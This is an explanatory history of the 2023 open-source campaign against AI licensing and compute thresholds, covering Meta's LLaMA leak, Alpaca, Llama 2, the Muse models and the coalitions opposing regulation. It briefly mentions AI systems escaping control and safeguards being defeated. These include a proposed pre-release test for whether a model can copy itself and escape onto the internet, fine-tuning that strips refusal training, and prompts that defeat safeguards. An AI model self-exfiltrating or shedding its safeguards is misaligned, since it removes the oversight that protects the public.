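# The 2023 open-source campaign against AI licensing and compute thresholds

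## What licensing and compute thresholds would have required

In 2023 AI companies, researchers and legislators proposed licensing the developers of the most capable AI models, so that nobody could build or release one without government permission. Related proposals would have attached legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The ideas spread through Washington, Brussels and London, and a loose alliance formed against them. It included Meta, the owner of Facebook; Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models for download; Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser; EleutherAI, a research group originally made up of volunteers; and many academics and startups. They argued that governments could not enforce such rules, that the rules would entrench the largest companies, and that security research would suffer. Licensing has since lost support in Washington.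 An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which AI companies share frontier models with federal evaluators, and according to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly forbids reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

### Models, weights and compute

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as a sizeable part of the public web, that people can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known example in 2023. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights. According to *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024), the weights start as random values that give the program no abilities, and training on massive amounts of data adjusts them until it can write software or pass the bar exam. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights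 and the computers to run them has the model.

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) says that with GPT-4, a customer's application sends a prompt to Microsoft's data centre and gets an output back, while the model stays in the data centre. The host can log requests, refuse some, change the model or close an account. Alternatively, the developer can post the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Many participants in the 2023 debate called such models "open-source" even when the terms of release restricted how people could use them.

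Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, specialised set of data, which changes its weights. It can teach a model to spot propaganda, and it can also strip out a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests. It costs very little next to the original training. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, cite a Stanford team that fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on sample answers from an OpenAI model, and so produced a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. (Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Later research found that the imitation fell short of the original.)

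Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It appeals to legislators because developers plan their training runs carefully and can tell in advance whether a model will exceed it. The figure 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP recurs in the 2023 proposals. By the estimates that Anderljung and colleagues used, this was perhaps more than any developer had yet used to train a model, and would have cost around $100 million for the computing alone.

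### From disclosure to licence

*AI Regulatory Alignment* (Stanford HAI, 2023) and the law review article it is based on, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024), compare four tools that governments might use: disclosure, registration, auditing and licensing. A fifth tool is reporting to a regulator. The five differ considerably in strictness, but people on both sides in 2023 sometimes treated them as the same.

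Disclosure requires a developer to publish information about a model, such as its training data, test results and known limits. Registration requires the developer to list the model in an official database. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed registration as the first step, because the public could not see who was responsible for the models it was starting to use. Under a reporting requirement, the developer regularly tells the government about large training runs, safety tests or accidents. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer or the model against a standard. None of these has to give the government a veto over release, although a law could make passing an audit a condition of release.

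A licensing requirement gives the government a veto over an activity. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, explains in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that a licence is first an act of exclusion, because the activity is illegal without one. A licence also puts duties on its holder. When the English Parliament began licensing alehouses in 1552 to control disorder in them, licensed publicans became responsible for their drinkers' behaviour.

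Suppose a law applied each tool both to a company that hosts its model and to a volunteer group that publishes weights.

| Tool | Company with a hosted model | Volunteer group that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Writes up data, tests and limits, and may have to reveal trade secrets | Often publishes most of this anyway, but must put it in the required form |
| Registration | Files the details through its legal department | Needs a person or legal entity to sign; the law must also settle who registers modified copies |
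| Reporting | Reports on training, tests and incidents, and can draw on its usage logs | Can report on training and tests, but has no record of what downloaders do |
| Audit | Pays the auditors and gives them access before and after release | Must find the money; an audit of the original does not cover altered versions |
| Licence | Waits for permission, then can lose it and have to switch the service off | Waits for permission before uploading; losing it later leaves every downloaded copy in use |

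The requirements up to and including the audit would mostly cause the volunteers difficulties with money and paperwork, which a government could ease with exemptions or subsidies. The licence would also cause them a problem that no subsidy would fix.

### Three proposals, May to July 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific reforms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would carry out audits. Senator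 Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a licence from a commission. Altman agreed that tools like OpenAI's should need a licence too.

Altman's proposal was narrower than that exchange suggests. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, and not for models with the capabilities of the time. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest answer was an amount of compute, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the line by capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source developers working below the line would have a different, lighter framework.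 His answer did not exempt open-weight models above the line. Two years later his emphasis had changed. Fortune (2025) reports that he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call nine days after the hearing, and its blueprint described how licensing would work. The company had an obvious stake, having built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 specialised chips for OpenAI's exclusive use. Microsoft proposed a new regulator that would issue two kinds of licence. The first, for developers of highly capable models, would require them to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess each model for dangerous capabilities, have insiders and outside experts test it before release, and monitor it afterwards. The second, for operators of the data centres used for these models, would set conditions on cybersecurity,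 physical security and possibly compliance with export controls. Operators would also check who their customers were, much as banks do, and might report computing use that looked like a large training run.

The blueprint treated a compute threshold as the best option available until someone could define dangerous capabilities well enough to write them into law. Its treatment of weights mattered more for open release. Microsoft called the weights the "crown jewels" of highly capable models, and said that they were trivial to move across borders and that many experts thought keeping them secret was essential for security. Its scheme would have permitted deployment only in licensed data centres and for approved uses, so a model above the threshold could hardly have been released for download. In September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed the similar licensing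 framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, gives the fullest argument. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, though not all of them endorsed every claim. It defines frontier models more narrowly than general usage does, as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. No existing model appeared to qualify, but Anderljung and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with such models.

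One difficulty Anderljung and colleagues describe is the "unexpected capabilities problem." A model's average error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. Some researchers argue that these jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would predict the jump. Users also discover abilities after release, as when they found that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems.

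The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control what a released model does. Users find prompts that defeat its safeguards, and skills useful for copywriting are also useful for propaganda. The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread, through routes such as open release, theft and imitation. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce and release AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one.

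"Frontier AI Regulation" recommends that governments develop safety standards, give regulators visibility through registration, reporting and whistleblower protection, and ensure that developers comply. Licensing is the strictest of several options for compliance, after voluntary certification and a supervisor with the power to fine. According to the paper, licensing suits only the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. This support for licensing is much more hesitant than Altman's answer to Kennedy.

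An appendix suggests exempting every model below about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to spare small and academic developers. It also describes a loophole in which someone publishes the weights of a model just under the threshold and someone else trains it further until it crosses. To close the loophole, the appendix suggests minimal requirements on the open release of models with ten or a hundred times less compute than the threshold. By the paper's cost estimates, these requirements would reach training runs costing somewhere between $1 million and $10 million, which more than a few giant companies could afford.

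### Why published weights are the hard case

Most of the licence conditions in these proposals assume that the developer still controls the model after release. Smith suggests that licensees monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs for dangerous behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments every few months, tighten safeguards when they learn something new, and remain able to withdraw a model at short notice. A company that hosts its model can do all of this. A group that has published the weights can still reassess the risks and release a corrected version, but it cannot see who is running the model, make anyone install the new version, or withdraw the original.

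Under the risk classes that Anderljung and colleagues sketch, developers could release open weights only for models in the safest class. If testers found no severe risk but notable uncertainty remained, the developer might have to keep the weights from high-risk recipients and monitor the model for, say, twelve months. If they found severe risks alongside some safe uses, the developer would check customers' identities and restrict fine-tuning. A developer that posted the weights publicly could not meet either set of conditions.

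The paper calls open release potentially an important public good, since it lowers costs and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. It compares holding back a dangerous model to the way security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the manufacturer has a patch. It counts a capability as dangerous only if the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could already do without it. Both sides would later appeal to this test, now known as marginal risk.

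### The case for asking permission first

A developer that has just finished training a frontier model does not know everything the model can do. If the company hosts the model and discovers a dangerous ability in the third month, it can block that ability or shut the service down. Nobody can do this once the weights are public. Fines and lawsuits come after the damage, which is tolerable for most products because money can compensate for most of the harm. They would not work for a pandemic, because money cannot make up for one and no regulator can fine the criminals or hostile governments who would start it. The rule therefore has to apply before release, and also during training, because a thief can copy the weights before the developer has decided whether to publish them.

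Wrongly approving a dangerous model is also a worse mistake than wrongly delaying a harmless one. A delay loses the developer time and makes the public wait for something useful, but a dangerous model can't be recalled once it gets out. Societies already accept prior permission for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants for this reason. A threshold near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would mainly burden companies that could afford to spend $100 million on a single training run, and everyone else could build on models that had already been checked.

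The argument is valid up to a point, but it depends heavily on the regulator's ability to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Smith, who favours licensing, concedes that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage. Stanford HAI pointed out that a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency, criteria for who qualifies and standards for testing before release, all of which would take months or years to set up. Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness at the May hearing, wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

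It also depends on frontier models remaining expensive, which Anderljung and colleagues list among their uncertainties. If millions of people could afford to build such a model, they write, governments might do better to regulate how people use it and to strengthen society's defences.

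## Meta's part, from the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

On 24 February 2023, almost three months before Altman's testimony, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. By July, Meta was offering the successor, Llama 2, to businesses for free and had become the largest backer of the campaign against licensing.

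### The leak

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the model's weights). Meta released the models under a noncommercial licence and offered access case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Meta said it was releasing them because few researchers had the resources to train or run a large model, which slowed work on bias, toxicity and misinformation.

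Meta deliberately kept the models small. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports training them on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more text than developers typically used for models of that size. Training this way costs more but makes the models cheaper to run. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many parameters, and it could run on a single graphics chip.

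The largest version took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is nearly 200 times less than the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the 2023 proposals. It is also below the lowest threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for open releases, so their compute rules would not have covered the model that set off the fight over published weights.

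On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so Meta had no central copy to delete. Within the week, Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that the leak had revived the argument over open and closed research. Meanwhile, hobbyists were shrinking the model to fit ordinary hardware. By 14 March it ran on an older Pixel 5 phone at about one token a second, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

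### Alpaca and the price of a derivative

LLaMA was awkward to use at first because it had not been trained to follow instructions and simply continued whatever text a user typed. A Stanford team fixed this on 13 March with Alpaca, the inexpensive imitation of ChatGPT that Anderljung and colleagues later cited.

To build Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions with human-written answers. Using these as examples, they had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89 times.

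That score overstates Alpaca's quality. The comparison was small, and Alpaca's own developers were the judges. They also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For instance, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

The $600 also excludes the largest expense, which was training LLaMA itself. Alpaca's three hours on eight chips come to 24 chip-hours. Training the largest LLaMA took about a million, and by proportion the smallest would have taken tens of thousands, all at Meta's expense. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who helped create Alpaca, told The Stanford Daily in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA. He did not expect the work to change the competition between the companies. Alpaca was evidence that adapting a good model had become cheap, so it mattered a great deal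 who released the good models.

The team put a content filter on its public demo and a hidden watermark in the output. It acknowledged that anyone who had the weights or trained their own copy could get around both. It later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter, but left the training data and recipe public.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They wrote that the company "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release, and compared its thin documentation with the much longer reports OpenAI had published on its closed models.

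Meta's announcement gives the charge some support. The only protections against misuse it described were the noncommercial licence and the vetting of applicants, and a single approved applicant could defeat both by uploading the model to a file-sharing network. Meta had published no evidence that it had assessed the risk, though it may have done so privately.

The senators' comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT was a weaker part of their case. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a fake son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote one. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, and Meta had not yet trained LLaMA to be an assistant. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how careful Meta's engineers were. It does illustrate the control a developer gives up by publishing weights, since anyone could now turn LLaMA into an assistant for about what Alpaca cost, without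 training it to refuse such requests.

The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had tried to track misuse of the model. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on its own servers, and whether it had guidelines for withholding a model that was too capable or had too many parameters. Another question was whether Meta had trained LLaMA on posts from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. The senators did not propose a licence or tell Meta to stop.

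They also conceded a good deal to the other side. They wrote that concentrating AI expertise in a few places could stifle competition and further entrench the big technology firms, and that open-source AI could help ensure that the field "is not dominated by a few select corporations." They accepted that outside researchers could do work on a downloaded model that they could not readily do on GPT-4. But they objected that a company can update and control a centralised model more effectively when people abuse it, at least at that stage of the technology.

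The open-source community mostly took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that it carried an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to next pressure the platforms that host open models, regulating open source without passing a law. William Falcon, who runs the startup Lightning AI, said it almost felt as though OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was working through OpenAI and was as frightened of open models as it had once been of Linux, the free operating system.

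Nobody offered evidence of coordination, and Weber's theory looked less plausible six weeks later, when Microsoft became Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2. Microsoft sells computing through its Azure cloud service, so it could make money from open models as well as from OpenAI's.

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, made a better argument. He granted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation. But it was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models, and not dramatically larger than what volunteers had already released. A laboratory backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since published a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. Manning was applying the marginal-risk test to a particular release. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was reproducing LLaMA's training data in the open, applied the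 same test to spam and said that spammers had much cheaper ways to write it.

Manning's argument holds for LLaMA because LLaMA was behind the frontier, but it would not hold for a release more capable than any other model available for download.

### Llama 2 and its supporters

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, though at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. On 18 July Meta (2023) released Llama 2, free for research and, unlike the first LLaMA, for commercial use, though the largest rival platforms needed Meta's permission to use it. Developers could get it through Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face. Meta counted more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. Llama 2 drew over 150,000 download requests in a week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

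The release came with much of what the senators had found missing. Meta's staff and outside contractors had tested the chat versions with hostile prompts and used the results in further training. The research paper listed known weaknesses, and an acceptable-use policy banned certain applications. Meta's announcement also claimed that open release was safer, not just a risk worth taking, because a generation of developers could stress-test the models and fix problems quickly.

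OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion. It once published its models but stopped because doing so was "just not wise", Confino (2023) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* on the day of the release. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, defended the decision on BBC radio the next morning. In contrast to Meta's enthusiasm, he said that the hype had run ahead of the technology and that the models Meta was releasing were in many ways quite stupid.

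If Llama 2 was safe to publish because outsiders would find its flaws, as the stress-testing argument held, the same should be true of a stronger successor. But if it was safe because it was not very capable, as Clegg argued, the case for openness gets weaker with each generation. Meta's written material was consistent with the second view. The announcement called an open approach right for "today's AI models", and the statement of support that Meta had gathered also used the word "today's" in its title and text.

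Meta (2023) published that statement the same day. It is three sentences long, and about 100 people signed it. They backed "an open innovation approach to AI" and said that opening the Llama models would let everyone benefit. The statement mentions no bill, licence or threshold. Its value to the campaign came from its signatories, who included university researchers from California to Kinshasa and Seoul, the Emirati minister for AI, and the chief technology officer of Hugging Face.

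Many signatories also stood to gain. Seven came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups that would rather not pay OpenAI for a model. Others were executives at Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which sell chips to people who run models themselves. The founder of Defined.ai, a marketplace for AI data, also signed, and her company called itself Meta's partner in *Defined.ai Partners with Meta to Launch Llama 2* (2023). These interests don't make the statement insincere, but they do make it weak evidence of disinterested expert opinion.

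### Why Meta gave its models away

OpenAI charges for the use of its models, so a free model of similar quality takes away customers and pushes its prices down. Meta makes its money from advertising. In 2023 it sold no access to its models and, unlike Microsoft, Google and Amazon, rented out no computing power. It wanted language models for its own products, such as chat in WhatsApp and Messenger and automatically written ads. Models were therefore an expense for Meta, and it stood to gain from anything that made them cheaper. It would also benefit if free models took revenue from Google, one of its main rivals in advertising.

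On an earnings call in April 2023, Zuckerberg said it was "way better if the industry standardizes on the basic tools we're using," The Logic reported. When outsiders build on the same tools as Meta, their improvements fit Meta's systems and cost it nothing. The company had already seen this with PyTorch, its free software for building neural networks, which became the industry's standard. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had publicly called open models key to the company's commercial success, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The senators held the remark against him.

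Licensing threatened this strategy because, under Microsoft's scheme, Meta would have lost the right to give its most capable models away. Meta could easily have afforded a licence, and it might even have done well in a market closed to smaller developers.

A commercial motive does not make an argument false, and Manning could hold the same view of LLaMA without an advertising business to protect. But the motive does affect how long Meta's support will last, because its interest in openness depended on Meta having more to gain from cheap models in general than from selling its own.

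### From Llama 4 to Muse

That balance shifted in 2025. Llama 4 was poorly received that spring, and in the summer Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI operations as Meta Superintelligence Labs, at great expense. He hired Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, to run it. Wang's name is on the 2023 statement of support.

In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg promised to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible. He added that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to retreat from open source.

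Meta did retreat from open releases for a while. On 8 April 2026 its new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares rose 6%. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta had once wanted to make such models cheap, but by the summer customers were paying for access to Muse Spark, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026).

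In August it partly reversed course. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words warning against leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few companies or governments. He also defended distillation, the technique behind Alpaca, while the Trump administration was promising to crack down on Chinese firms that used it on American models. He wrote that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe", as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He also wanted the United States to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, found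 that the essay never mentions advertising, which was then bringing Meta $59.36 billion a quarter.

The larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end desktop Macs. The licence has limited commercial terms. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and reported that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own risk framework. In August, Zuckerberg had said that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This is roughly the pre-release testing against fixed criteria that the 2023 licensing proposals called for, except that no government can veto a release.

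By October Meta also had a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had launched it in September and would not say whether it would publish the weights. The open version came from the 1.2 generation.

Safety could explain this pattern, since Meta did more testing and training before it released a strong model, but commercial motives explain it at least as well. A company that sells its newest model and gives away an older one keeps its paying customers while getting outside developers to build on its tools. Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta did not release openly, trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding benchmark, according to Fortune (2026), so Meta was not holding back a uniquely capable system.

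Meta could withdraw its support for the 2023 campaign at any time, although everyone who had downloaded Llama 2 could go on using and altering it. Few of them could pay for the next training run, and keeping open release legal did not oblige Meta to release anything. The campaign's claims that licensing was unenforceable or bad for security research did not depend on Meta's conduct, but its promise that open models would prevent a few companies from controlling AI did, at least in the United States, because someone had to keep paying for models good enough to compete.

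## Who joined the campaign and what they signed

Meta supplied the campaign's best-known models, but its commercial motives made it easy for the senators to criticize. The campaign also needed members with other motives, and it attracted a varied group. Nobody directed them, so the best evidence of who belonged is what they signed or joined: Mozilla's statement of October 2023, the AI Alliance that December, and a letter to Washington in July 2026.

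### What the members stood to gain

Like Meta, most of the large companies in the campaign made their money from something other than selling access to models. Dell sold servers, AMD and Intel sold chips, and IBM sold software and cloud services to businesses. A customer who downloads a free model still has to buy those things. None of these companies had a model to rival GPT-4, so a licensing regime would have protected companies that sold access to models rather than them.

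For startups that trained their own models, such as Mistral in Paris and Stability AI in London, publishing weights was a cheap way to win users from better-known rivals. Licensing requirements would have threatened this strategy, although probably not at once. Few startups could afford a training run near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2023, so they were mostly defending models they hoped to build later. Hugging Face depended on other people uploading models to its website, and it was the obvious target if lawmakers put pressure on platforms instead of developers, as Thierer had predicted.

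The Linux Foundation, Creative Commons and the Open Source Initiative maintain the software projects, licences and definitions that sharing depends on. Mozilla is harder to classify. *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a submission to the US Senate by Mozilla Foundation president Mark Surman, described Mozilla as both a non-profit foundation and a tech company. Its businesses included Mozilla.ai, a startup working on open language models, so Mozilla had a small commercial stake.

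Academics needed model weights for their research, since someone studying why a model gives biased answers can learn far more by examining its weights than by chatting with it.

Civil-society groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now and the AI Now Institute sold no models, platforms or chips. They wanted outsiders to be able to check AI systems for discrimination and security flaws, and several had spent years criticising Meta. Their participation is the best evidence that the campaign was not purely commercial. But they signed something much vaguer than a position on licensing.

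### The statement of 31 October 2023

Mozilla published its statement the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It organised the statement with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, and the two later held a series of meetings on openness, according to Mozilla. The order was already final, so the signatories could hope to influence only the talks at Bletchley and later rules.

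Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is about a page long. Its signatories concede that criminals can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but they say the same of proprietary technology. They ask for investment in openness so that independent researchers can study what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause, regulators get help adopting tools to monitor large AI systems, and new companies that want to build AI responsibly can enter the market more easily. The request about regulators is odd for a campaign against regulation, since it would help governments see more of what developers are doing.

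The text does not contain the words "licence", "threshold" or "compute". In the closest passage, the signatories warn that rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition, but they do not specify which kind is wrong. They most sharply criticise the idea that tight, proprietary control of foundation models is the *only* way to prevent large-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst."

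Few people on the other side had claimed that. Even Anderljung and colleagues would have allowed open release of the safest models, and Altman wanted lighter rules for models below his proposed threshold. Someone who favoured licences for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and free release below that could have signed Mozilla's statement without contradicting themselves.

The signatories admitted that they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released." They did not define "open", which they described as still under debate. This made it easier for Stefano Maffulli, who ran the Open Source Initiative, to sign the same text as Meta's staff.

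More than 1,500 people signed within about a week, and the total eventually reached 1,821. The signatures show that many respected people rejected the assumption that safety requires secrecy, which was worth establishing just before an AI safety summit. Signing did not necessarily mean opposing licensing.

The first 82 signatories were a strange mixture. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau signed from Meta. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, signed along with his colleagues Charles Gorintin and Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Anjney Midha signed from Andreessen Horowitz. Eight signatories came from Mozilla, counting its fellowship and investment fund.

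Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who had long accused Facebook of spreading disinformation, signed before anyone from Meta or Mistral. Amba Kak of AI Now and Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition, also signed. Both had built their careers on holding technology companies to account and had little reason to help Meta.

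Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for digital affairs, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's minister for digital affairs, also signed while in office. Barrot's signature fitted his government's interests, because France was then negotiating the EU's AI Act and Mistral was its best hope for a national AI champion.

### Mozilla's third way

Surman and Camille François, the Columbia researcher whose name comes first on the statement, were more explicit a week later. In Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), they regretted that people at the Bletchley summit had made approving "nods" towards licensing large language models. They quoted the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued that licensing would increase concentration and might worsen the risks of AI. Narayanan had also signed the statement.

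The two also warned that some people were using the fear of human extinction to propose measures that would "shut down open-source AI", and linked to coverage of Altman's testimony as an example. This was an exaggeration, since neither Microsoft nor Altman had proposed stopping people from publishing smaller models.

The "third way" in the title was a position between unbridled optimism about AI and existential fear of it. Surman and François wanted regulation that protects people from harm and holds companies accountable for harm they cause, and they noted that the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law. They dismissed self-regulation by AI companies as not really governance. They wanted governments to enforce competition law immediately and to adopt rules that restrain dominant firms in advance, such as those in a digital markets bill then before the British Parliament. They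 also wanted open-source AI so that smaller firms could build with it, though they granted that companies could use it to consolidate power.

Much of this programme would have affected Meta. Surman and François complained that social media platforms had bought up or shut down their competitors over the previous decade, and Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp are the standard examples. Mozilla was asking governments to restrain companies like Meta in the same month that it welcomed the signature of Meta's chief AI scientist. Surman and François saw no problem with this and were pleased that supporters had come from "surprising places." Such an alliance will struggle to agree on an alternative to licensing, even if its members can agree to oppose it.

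In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, led a letter to the US Commerce Department, which was collecting views on open weights under Biden's order. Mozilla (2024) quotes the letter as urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models. This request was more specific than the October statement but still left room for some regulation.

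### The AI Alliance

On 5 December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 other members. About a third of the launch members were universities, including Yale, Imperial College London and the University of Tokyo. The companies included AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face and Stability AI. CERN and two US government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation, also joined.

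Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* pointed out that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Amazon were missing from the alliance. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research laboratory, complained that a "very small number of institutions" had dominated a year of discussion about AI. He replied "You know who" when Weiss (2023) asked him which ones he meant, in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*.

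The AI Alliance planned to build tests and safety tools, support open foundation models, promote software for AI chips, train people, inform the public and policymakers, and encourage open development through events and other initiatives. The work on chips suited AMD, Intel and the startup Cerebras, which were trying to sell alternatives to Nvidia's hardware and needed software that would run on them. The policy work was to include advice on "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI, which Montgomery had recommended to the Senate in May.

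Membership did not oblige anyone to publish a model. Nick Clegg of Meta said the Alliance would help its members make progress "whether models are shared openly or not." Universities had another reason to get along with IBM, which according to Weiss had committed about $100 million to university AI research over five years. The analyst Andy Thurai told SiliconANGLE (2023) that IBM might benefit if other members started using its chips, cloud and software, but he was very sceptical that most of the other companies would gain much. He thought the launch looked more like an "attention-seeking headline than anything concrete."

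He was partly wrong, because the Alliance lasted and began lobbying. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It argued that the bill would burden open-source developers, limit startups' access to advanced models and make people more reliant on proprietary systems. It asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did so that September. Many others had also lobbied for a veto, so it is hard to say how much the Alliance contributed. Its statement spoke for "members of the AI Alliance" without naming any, and some members, such as NASA, probably had no position on the bill.

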